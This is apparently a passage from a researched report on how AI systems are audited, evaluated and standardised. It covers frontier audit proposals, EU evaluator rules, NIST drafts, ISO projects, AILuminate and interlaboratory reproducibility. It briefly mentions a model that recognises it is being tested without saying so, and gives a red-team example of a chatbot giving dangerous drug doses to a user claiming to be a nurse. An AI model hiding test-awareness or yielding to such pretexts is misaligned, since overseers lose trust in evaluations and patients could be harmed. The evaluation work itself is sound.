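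The list could help an auditor avoid leaving something out. But agreeing on what an audit's scope and acceptance criteria should be is much harder than agreeing that they should be clear. The researchers have not yet tested the requirements in real audits, so it is unclear whether using them would make two auditors more likely to reach the same conclusion.

### A proposal for auditing frontier AI companies

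Access is particularly important for the most capable AI systems, because their developers keep many details secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way for independent auditors to examine these developers. It defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check developers' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with relevant standards. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems and might benefit from more demand for audits, although the paper notes that the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

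The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. They could see inside models, review training processes and governance records, check how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff. To protect secrets, some members of the audit team might read sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might also summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

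Brundage and colleagues recognise that not every audit can be this thorough, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. The authors recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they can rely less on the company's statements and assess its risks more broadly. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
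- AAL-3 requires auditors to take less on trust, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 is the highest level, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no comparable scale. A hospital cannot tell from the certificate whether the auditor saw the maker's source code or accepted a summary of it.

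The proposal also differs in how long an audit result would last. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings about a frontier system could become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, investigate after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for faster-changing ones. For the triage model, a finding of 90% sensitivity might apply only to a named version and would lapse when the maker retrained it.

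### Who would audit these auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, whose auditor also sold it consulting services. This non-profit organisation inspects the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the board and approves its standards. An equivalent for AI would also need government approval for its standards, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

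ISO's accreditation system already has some of these features, but it is voluntary. A body with the PCAOB's legal powers could keep a poor auditor out of the market. It would also need standards to audit against. The rules for showing that an AI model is safe are less settled than the detailed accounting rules for reporting a company's revenue. According to the proposal itself, auditing requires meaningful safety and security standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

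The authors also want independent researchers to assess the quality of audits and publish their findings. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit.

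To check quality, the oversight body could have two teams audit the same company separately and see whether they agree. This would be expensive, but the body could do it for a small sample of audits. Frequent disagreement would show that the result depended on who did the audit, but agreement would not prove that the teams were right, since both might accept the same misleading document.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to spread good practices and effective safeguards among the developers they work with. But under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not recommend specific solutions to a client, because it might later have to judge its own advice. A frontier auditor who suggested a safeguard and later assessed it would face the same problem.

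### Does a standard turn auditing into box-ticking?

An audit standard can encourage companies to produce whatever the auditor will ask for. If auditors always check for a signed risk assessment, developers will have one, whether or not anybody uses it to make decisions. A fixed list of checks can also go out of date, and auditors may spend their time on old risks and miss new ones.

Brundage and colleagues share this concern and name the "checkbox exercise" as one of the main dangers for frontier auditing. They propose standardising the process but leaving auditors free to choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Auditors could set their own metrics and criteria, instead of only confirming results on tests the company had chosen. They would also protect the criteria against gaming. The oversight body would need to be able to change its standards as fast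 as the industry changes.

This would make it harder for a developer to prepare only for the audit, but also make audits harder to compare. If one auditor spends two days testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks and another spends a month, their reports may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. A standard report format and the assurance levels would help readers notice this difference, but would not remove it. A reasonable compromise might be a small set of tests that every auditor has to run in the same way, plus time for each to investigate whatever looks suspicious.

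### Europe's requirements for external evaluators

The European Commission is working out who should count as a qualified evaluator. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm. A code of practice sets out how providers can comply, including by bringing in external evaluators. The European think tank interface argued that the code should require third-party assessments by default and exempt providers only if they had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It also called for the Commission's AI Office to accredit evaluators.

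The AI Office has since proposed a system for scoring external evaluators. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal at a workshop in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026. Evaluators would need expertise in both the relevant risks and model testing, and the provider should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. An evaluator that was excellent at testing for cyberattacks but earned most of its income from one developer might score well on qualifications but badly on independence.

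The participants were broadly positive but suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office cautions that its views may change as the field develops. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop says that the work concerns evaluators whom providers hire, not the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model.

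The AI Office plans another workshop for January 2027, on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They could learn much more than an outside tester, but they might also come to see problems the way the company's staff do. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the workshop therefore raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. It also asks who should grade the evaluators, how long a provider could delay publication of their findings, and whether a report should indicate that redacted material affects its conclusions. Another question is how to count work done under confidentiality agreements, since some of the most experienced evaluators may have little they can show their graders.

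## How do public agencies and benchmark makers prepare methods for standardisation?

Standards committees rarely invent the test methods that laboratories and auditors need. Their members mostly negotiate over text and techniques that others bring them, so a standard on AI testing depends heavily on work done before the first ballot. Much of this work comes from NIST, Singapore's government, a network of public AI institutes, and MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium that builds benchmarks.

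### Which topics are ready?

In *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5, 2024), NIST explains that the science has to come first because a standard that gets ahead of it may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". For example, if a committee required makers of triage models to score the models' written explanations with ROUGE, every maker would have to publish a number that might be meaningless, because ROUGE matches words and can give a high score to a text with the opposite meaning.

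NIST sorted possible topics into three tiers. It considered how clearly people needed a standard, how much international involvement would help, how much setting a standard soon would achieve, and whether the scientific groundwork existed.

- Urgent and ready: terminology, test methods and metrics, risk management, security and privacy, and training data, among others.
- Needed, but not yet mature: measuring the energy that models use, conformity assessment, and datasets for testing.
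- Needed, but lacking foundations: techniques for explaining a model's decisions, and ways to arrange how people and AI work together.

Test datasets are in the second tier partly because people must agree on what to test and how to test it before they can choose shared data. Conformity assessment also has to wait, because an assessor needs a standard to assess against.

The first tier is less ready than its name implies, because a topic could qualify even if only one of its sub-topics was ready. Within testing, NIST thought there was a good basis for standards on tests for bias and on general methods, such as showing that a score measures what it is supposed to. It wanted more research on red teaming, on effects on people in realistic settings, and on whether safeguards work. It was also unsure which methods best suit some kinds of risk, including risks to safety. Most of the areas NIST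 considered unready would matter to a hospital choosing a triage model.

These were qualitative judgements, and NIST acknowledged that the field needs a more rigorous way to decide when a topic is ready. For example, it cited its own forthcoming document, AI 200-2, as part of the "rich platform" for standards on testing, but did not publish a draft until August 2026.

### From an idea to a "zero draft"

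NIST began a pilot project called Zero Drafts in March 2025 to prepare proposals for standards bodies. According to NIST, people kept telling it that AI standards needed to arrive faster and to draw on a wider range of expertise. These aims conflict, because a larger group usually takes longer to agree. NIST's answer is to collect most of the comments before the formal process starts. It works in four steps:

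1. NIST suggests topics and asks which ones to prioritise and how to define them.
2. It publishes an outline or concept paper for each topic it selects, and invites comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after further comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

NIST proposed four topics for its zero drafts and took up two, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the NIST official who leads the project. The two are public documentation of AI datasets and models, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST set aside technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content and a map of the parts of AI systems, but may return to both if the project continues.

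The TEVV draft would go first to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If that committee proposed it and SC 42 accepted it, the usual drafting and voting would follow. NIST expects to have no more influence at that point than a typical contributor.

It is too early to tell whether the pilot saves time. NIST took 16 months to go from the launch to its first full draft. A zero draft that took as long would make the standard appear sooner only if it saved the standards committee more than 16 months of work. Later drafts may be quicker, since NIST won't have to design the process again, and the wider consultation could be worthwhile even if it saves no time.

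### A testing standard without test methods

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline released on 29 July, proposes a framework to help organisations design their own tests. NIST left out detailed instructions because methods are changing too quickly, and put descriptions of common methods in an appendix it calls "necessarily incomplete".

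The outline tries to define the four terms. Evaluation is the broadest and means any documented determination of how far something meets stated criteria. Verification means checking whether a product matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. Testing is one of several evaluation methods and follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. The triage model could therefore pass verification by reaching the 90% sensitivity in its specification, but fail validation because it raises more alarms than the hospital's nurses can handle.

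The rest of the outline covers how an organisation sets objectives, turns them into things it can measure, and pays for the work. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model. Even good tests would then miss weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure. NIST also says some objectives, including heavily debated ethical ones, may never be fully testable.

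NIST accepted comments until 12 September 2025. Several commenters wanted methods moved out of the appendix. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, asked NIST to make adversarial testing, such as red teaming, a core step for high-risk systems. TechNet also asked for a section on AI agents, which can act by themselves, and a scheme for classifying flaws by severity. The US Chamber of Commerce made similar requests in its letter, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025). All eight of the Chamber's points also appear in TechNet's comment, so the two letters may not be independent evidence of what businesses want.

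TechNet also asked for a library of mathematically defined metrics so that customers could compare results from different vendors. But it praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods, and it wanted organisations to choose metrics from the library to suit their own circumstances. If one maker of a triage tool chose sensitivity and another chose F1, the library would help customers understand each result, but they still couldn't compare the two.

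Other objections concerned the framework's scope. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI developers, argued that narrow and general-purpose systems need different guidance. A model that looks for pneumonia in X-rays has a limited range of inputs and outputs, so its risks are fairly easy to list in advance, whereas nobody can list everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) therefore called for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It also asked NIST to separate tests of models from tests of complete systems, and to clarify whether the standard would cover conformity assessment. A developer looking for faults and a certifier deciding whether a product meets a requirement may use the same test for different purposes.

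In *ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025), the American College of Radiology said the outline paid too little attention to monitoring after release. It also wanted a table reconciling NIST's terms with those in ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard, noting that people in healthcare may say "validation" where NIST would say "evaluation". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, thought NIST had treated TEVV as the whole of AI evaluation when it is one approach among several. It wanted NIST to draw more on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, including checks on whether a repeated test gives the same result. The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, said the outline lacked safeguards that people in marginalised communities need.

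Most of these comments ask NIST to add something. NIST could satisfy many of them at once, but the document would get longer without specifying which test to run. On 30 July 2026, a year after the outline appeared, NIST's project page still listed no full TEVV draft.

### The first full draft

Work on documentation went faster. In September 2025, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) set out the planned clauses and narrowed the scope to datasets and models, leaving out complete AI systems. The full text, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), followed in July 2026. Its templates list what a developer should or could disclose, and it gives advice on common trade-offs. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the templates are meant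 partly for organisations that lack the resources to develop their own.

NIST took comments until 16 September 2026. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many serious risks come from how components interact, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports. For the triage model, a completed template might accurately describe the training records and error rates but omit the hospital's record software. The group wanted NIST to acknowledge this gap and commit to covering systems later.

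A template is easier to agree on than a test because a developer with a poor result can still fill in the template. A template could still help with testing, because if two developers both disclose where their test patients came from, a hospital can at least see why their scores might differ.

### Building an assessment with TEVV-Athlon

NIST's delayed AI 200-2 takes the idea of a framework further. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 6 October. The name is a play on "decathlon", and a system goes through a set of "events". These events, together with "tools", produce data on "blocks", which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. Each organisation chooses its own events, tools and blocks.

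Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. The hospital might go through them like this:

1. Articulate and organise. The hospital decides that it mainly wants to avoid delays for stroke patients.
2. Define and construct. It chooses to measure missed strokes and nurses' responses to the model. One event is a run on its own past records, and another is a simulated shift with nurses. Its tools include a stopwatch and a questionnaire.
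3. Apply and measure. It holds the events and collects the results.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It considers the results together and asks what they leave uncertain.

Suppose the model flags 95% of strokes in the records, but nurses override a third of its flags during the simulated shift. If they override correct flags as often as wrong ones, only about 63% of stroke patients will benefit from a flag. The hospital would not have discovered this from the records alone, and it might change the nurses' training before changing the model.

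Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, likes the absence of a standard list of tests because he shares the worry that audits can become box-ticking. He points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. He expects pressure to turn TEVV-Athlon itself into a checklist.

Marks is right that a flexible assessment can reveal more about a particular hospital. But a maker that is free to choose the events can pick ones its model handles well. An outsider would need to know what the maker left out and why, which is harder to check than a score on a test that everyone takes.

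### Agreeing on how to run a benchmark

On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also released a draft of AI 800-2, which covers the narrower subject of tests that a computer can run and mark automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the draft's practices into three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST describes them as preliminary.

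The comment period closed on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy, since an AI agent that succeeds on average may still fail unpredictably. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and 17 other organisations asked for explicit civil rights requirements and for benchmarks in areas such as housing and lending (EPIC, 2026).

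In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guidance for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks. The network began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance still cites the January draft of AI 800-2.

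The members agreed on a sequence of steps. Evaluators first state why they are testing and define what they want to measure. They then look for benchmarks that measure it, inspect the questions where possible, and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard. Before the full run, they write down the procedure and try it on a small sample. Afterwards, they keep complete logs and read some of the transcripts, because an average score may not reveal that a model misunderstood its instructions or found the answers online.

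The advice on prompts is the most specific. A model may do badly because the task was poorly worded, so evaluators often try several versions. If they try 20 prompts on the same questions and report the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. With a benchmark of 1,000 questions, an evaluator might explore with five, use 745 to improve the prompt, and keep 250 for the final score. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large benchmark could keep a much larger share for the final score.

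If another AI model marks the answers, the network wants evaluators to compare that model's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. The network also warns that automation can influence what people choose to measure. For example, a team might test whether the triage model's explanation names the correct symptom because software can check that more easily than whether the explanation would help a nurse.

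The members agreed that the marking must be the same for every model, but they did not settle how strictly evaluators should standardise the prompts. The wording and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best. If model A beats model B when both get the same prompt, but loses when each gets the prompt that suits it, two evaluators could follow the guidance and publish opposite rankings, although each would have to document their method.

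Subjects outside the scope include red teaming, AI agents, tests by specialists, how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and whether access to a model helps people carry out a task. The scope also excludes how to build a new benchmark and how to interpret the results, so the members have agreed on how to produce a score but not on what to conclude from it.

Within the scope, the network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice and which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. There is also no established way to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested but does not mention it.

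Even the vocabulary is unsettled. In NIST's TEVV outline, "evaluation" means determining how far something meets its criteria. The network uses the word for a set of tasks presented to a model, and notes that others would call this a benchmark. The two sources are closely related, since NIST is a US agency and the United States belongs to the network, but a committee that borrowed from both documents would have to choose between their meanings.

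### Singapore's toolkits and ISO/IEC 42119-8

Singapore built its own testing tools and then proposed an international standard. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the AI Verify Toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications based on large language models. A related tool, Moonshot, comes with many public benchmarks and runs them on a chosen model. The starter kit also covers how to choose a metric that suits a business's aims, for example whether an employer screening job applicants should favour recall or precision.

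The 2025 proposal became ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers systems that produce text in response to written prompts. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence* sets out the case for it. Organisations test such systems with little consistency, and the proposers say that developers are increasingly asking for a common approach. They point to joint testing exercises that the network of AI institutes held in November 2024 and February 2025.

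The document would cover benchmarking and red teaming, which complement each other. A benchmark might show that a hospital chatbot refuses 98% of a fixed set of requests for dangerous drug doses, while a red team might discover that it answers them when the user claims to be a nurse. The project covers only attacks that use prompts, not others such as corrupting the training data.

The proposed document would describe what a suitable assessment should achieve and which concerns it should cover. The proposers do not intend to specify quantities such as the minimum number of prompts. Leaving these out should make agreement easier, but a laboratory that sends 100 prompts and one that sends 10,000 might both comply.

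42119-8 is meant to build on two unfinished documents: 42119-7, the part of the same series on red teaming, and ISO/IEC 23282, which covers the evaluation of language systems. SC 42 plans to coordinate the projects to avoid duplication. If either document is late or its approach changes, 42119-8 may be delayed or need revision.

SC 42 considered the project at a plenary meeting in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended, according to a report in the trade publication IDM, *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Singapore calls 42119-8 the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, but in June 2026 ISO listed it as a newly registered project with a draft prepared by a working group. It is planned as a Technical Specification, not a full International Standard.

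In 2024, NIST thought that red teaming needed more study before anyone could standardise it. Singapore's proposal gives the lack of consistency as a reason to write a standard, whereas NIST might have taken it as a sign that the methods were immature. Both could be right if the committee limits the standard to matters such as terms, planning and documentation. Requiring a set number of prompts or a fixed scoring formula would need much better evidence than the proposal provides.

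### When a benchmark maker joins the committee

MLCommons is best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software. It also makes AILuminate, which tests how safely chatbots respond. Version 1.0 of AILuminate, released in December 2024, uses prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Other AI models check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and the chatbot gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent".

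AILuminate sets most grades by comparing a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers with a reference rate based on existing models. A chatbot is "good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "poor" if it is more than three times as high. If the reference rate were 2%, a chatbot at 2.5% would be "good" and one at 7% would be "poor". An "excellent" grade requires a rate below 0.1%, whatever the reference rate. AILuminate specifies the prompts, the marking and the scale, all of which TEVV-Athlon leaves to the user.

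MLCommons takes part in SC 42's work and is contributing to 42119-8, which it describes as an attempt to define what makes a benchmark useful. It is also working on ISO/IEC 42003, the guidance for companies that adopt ISO/IEC 42001. It wants that guidance to show how benchmarks can inform development throughout, not only serve as a final check. MLCommons reports that two other parts of the 42119 series already refer to its benchmarks. The benchmarks are only examples there, so a company can follow either document without running an MLCommons test.

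MLCommons brings practical experience to the committee, having had to decide how to write prompts, keep tests relevant and mark thousands of answers. It also has an interest in the outcome, because rival benchmarks would be at a disadvantage if the committee defined a good benchmark in terms that closely matched MLCommons's own, AILuminate. MLCommons is open about this, and itself quotes the saying that "standards are made by those in the room". National bodies still have to approve the text, but many may have no benchmark experts to question it.

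### A framework or a fixed test?

The documents differ mainly in how much they leave to the user.

| Document or test | What it fixes | What the user decides | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's TEVV outline | Terms and general process | Objectives, methods, metrics | Outline, July 2025 |
| TEVV-Athlon (AI 200-2) | Four stages | Events, tools, blocks | Draft, August 2026 |
| AI 800-2 | Practices for benchmark tests | Benchmark, settings | Draft, January 2026 |
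| The network's guidance | Steps for running and recording tests | Benchmark, prompts, number of questions | Published, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Concerns to cover, some requirements | Quantities such as the number of prompts | Registered project, June 2026 |
| AILuminate | Prompts, marking, grades | Which system to test | In use |

A framework is easier to agree on than a specific test because it does not give any developer's model a bad score. A developer whose model is weak at medical questions can support a rule that evaluators must define their objectives, but may well oppose a compulsory medical test. Frameworks also suit more situations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents TEVV-Athlon as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests", and NIST intends it for everything from simple statistical models to AI agents.

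NIST also runs a fixed test, an evaluation programme called AITE, which starts with models that interpret both images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme keeps its test data hidden so that developers cannot train on them. All the models face the same questions, which makes their scores easier to compare because no developer can pick an easier test.

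Suppose two hospitals each use TEVV-Athlon to assess a different triage model. One tests for missed strokes among elderly patients, and the other tests how quickly nurses respond to alarms about children. Both may make sensible decisions, but a third hospital could not use their reports to choose between the models. It could if both had tested on the same 1,000 records, although the model that scored higher might still do badly on the third hospital's patients.

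As with audits, the third hospital would be better off with both a shared test and a local assessment. The public agencies have made more progress on frameworks for the local assessment. For the shared test, they would have to agree on the patients, the correct answers and the scoring, and then show that different laboratories get the same result when they run it.

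## Can independent laboratories get the same score from a new rubric?

When a standard specifies a test method, laboratories in different countries should be able to follow the text, test the same thing and get results within a known margin of each other. Chemists and microbiologists measure that margin by sending the same samples to several laboratories and comparing the results. Public institutes have run three joint exercises for AI since 2024. On an old mathematics benchmark, the institutes' scores came within two points of each other, but only after they had compared code. Agreement is proving much harder to reach on tests that depend on a rubric.

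### How ISO measures disagreement

ISO 5725 is the general standard for this kind of comparison. Its first part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), defines repeatability as how close results are when one operator repeats a test on identical items, with the same equipment and within a short time. Reproducibility is how close results are when different laboratories apply the same method to identical items with their own staff and equipment.

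ISO treats each result, y, as the sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the average over all laboratories, B is the distance between one laboratory's own average and m, and e is the random error in a single measurement. A laboratory with a badly adjusted scale has a large B, however carefully it repeats the weighing. The variances add up too:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

The reproducibility variance, s_R², is the variance within laboratories, s_r², plus the variance between them, s_L². To estimate these two variances, the organisers of a trial send the same materials to several laboratories, and each laboratory tests every material the same number of times. ISO's 2019 edition of Part 2 describes the procedure, and the 2025 edition changed little apart from typos, subscripts and references.

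For example, three laboratories might use the same rubric to grade the triage model's written explanations of its decisions. Each would run the whole test three times and report the percentage of explanations that pass.

| Laboratory | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| B | 91 | 92 | 93 | 92 |
| C | 84 | 85 | 86 | 85 |

The variance within each laboratory is 1. The variance of the three laboratory averages is about 12.3, of which about 0.3 comes from random error within the laboratories, so the variance between laboratories is 12. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the within-laboratory and between-laboratory variances, 13, and its square root, the reproducibility standard deviation, is 3.6 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two runs in the same laboratory will differ by less than 2.8 points 95% of the time. For two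 runs in different laboratories, the limit is 10 points, so a hospital that saw only Laboratory B's results would greatly overestimate the test's precision.

Real trials need more than three laboratories, and some laboratories usually make errors. *Results of an interlaboratory method performance study*, which tested a way to measure silver nanoparticles in chicken meat, excluded laboratories with consistently high bias or variance before calculating the margin. This is normal practice, but it means the published margin describes only the laboratories that did the test well.

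ISO 5725 does not fit AI tests perfectly. It covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. A pass rate probably qualifies, because the value can be calculated from many observations, but a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" on one answer does not. ISO's basic procedure is also meant for methods that are already standardised and regularly used in several laboratories. A new rubric meets neither condition, although ISO allows a trial to make a preliminary estimate.

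Somebody also has to decide whether the margin is small enough. Parker, Hamilton and Goeres (2018) found in *Reproducibility of antimicrobial test methods* that even guidance from standards organisations was vague on this or did not cover it. They propose that the people who rely on a test state the largest error they can accept, δ, and the share of tests that must fall within it. For a share of 90%, the reproducibility standard deviation found in a large trial should be no more than about δ/1.645. If the hospital could accept an error of three points, the limit would be 1.8, half the figure for the three laboratories above.

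### How close have national institutes come?

In late 2024, the US, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

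The institutes then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they let the model reason. Correcting Singapore's score to 96.2% reduced the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores from 6.5 points to 1.6, and the standard deviation from 3.4 points to 0.9.

This result is encouraging, but the institutes reached it by debugging together rather than by following written instructions. The original gap is probably a better estimate of how much laboratories' scores would differ if they worked separately from a loose agreement. GSM8K is also an easy case, because each problem has one right answer and the model got nearly all of them right.

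On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The US institute spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others gave basic instructions. The same model received F1 scores of 82.7 in the United States, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain, a gap of more than nine points between the highest and lowest.

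The later exercises were larger but provide less evidence about agreement between laboratories. The second tested two models in ten languages. The third, on AI agents, had one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore ran the main tests in the first strand while other members translated tasks and graded results. In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office all ran tests, starting from a common set-up. But the statistical model for these results has terms for prompts, tools and other settings and none for the institute, so it does not estimate the variance between laboratories.

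This division of labour was typical. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the institutes that led each joint exercise also ran the evaluation and built the tools to analyse it. Kenya wrote new tasks for the agent exercise but ran no models. Sharing the work this way makes sense if the aim is to learn how to test agents in many languages, but in an interlaboratory trial every laboratory has to do the whole test.

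### How much of a score is luck?

Even if every laboratory did everything in the same way, scores would vary with the choice of questions. Suppose a laboratory draws 200 independent questions from a large pool, and the system passes 80% of them. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 5.5 points either way, from 74.5% to 85.5%.

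Suppose the pass mark is 80% and the system's true rate is exactly 80%. The system will fail a 200-question test about 46% of the time. Two laboratories that each draw their own 200 questions will reach opposite verdicts about half the time, even if neither makes a mistake. To pass 95% of such tests, the system would need a true rate of about 84%. Makers of disinfectants face the same problem. Parker and colleagues calculate that if a product must cut the count to a thousandth in one test on bacterial spores, its makers should aim for a hundred-thousandth.

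Adding questions to the test reduces the error, but slowly. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, and an interval of one point either way would take more than 6,000 questions. The error is largest for systems that score near the middle of the range. With 200 questions, it is 3.5 points for a system that passes half of them and one point for a system that passes 98%.

If two laboratories use the same 200 questions, luck in the choice of questions affects both equally, so it cannot explain why their scores differ. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST guidance AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators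 often report one number without saying which they mean.

The distinction affects how much a laboratory gains by repeating a test. If half the variance in the 200-question example comes from differences between questions and half from the model's inconsistency on the same question, the standard error after one run is 2.0 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.8 for generalised accuracy. Ten runs reduce this to 0.6 for benchmark accuracy but only to 2.1 for generalised accuracy, because the laboratory still has only 200 questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

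Keller and colleagues separate the two sources of variance with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Some of the models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. These models were less consistent when they repeated the same logic puzzle, while their results on the table problems varied more from question to question. A laboratory would therefore do better to repeat the logic puzzles more times and to add more table problems. The method often gives narrower intervals than a simple average, but it relies on more assumptions, which the laboratory has to check.

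Repetition matters even more when a system has to succeed every time. An agent that succeeds in 95% of attempts has only about a 5% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row, if the attempts are independent. But it will often succeed in its first five attempts, and a laboratory that treated that result as the agent's true success rate would predict a perfect record. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tested such predictions on three datasets. With five trials per task, the simple calculation was wrong by 13 to 15 points on average. A method that first estimated how success rates varied across tasks reduced the error to between 1.4 and 6.6 points. The simple calculation still did better on two of the datasets when the laboratory had run at least as many trials as the successes it wanted to predict.

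### What else changes the score?

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. In the cybersecurity strand of the agent exercise, two models, labelled E and F, each made ten attempts at the 79 hacking puzzles in a benchmark called Intercode. Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the puzzles, and Model F did so on 57%. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

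The institutes also changed one setting at a time to see how much it mattered.

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one new prompt, and Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8% with another |
| Randomness setting ("temperature"), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%; no clear effect on Model F |
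| Tools | Removing one tool lowered scores slightly, and both models found ways round its absence |
| Limit on the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |

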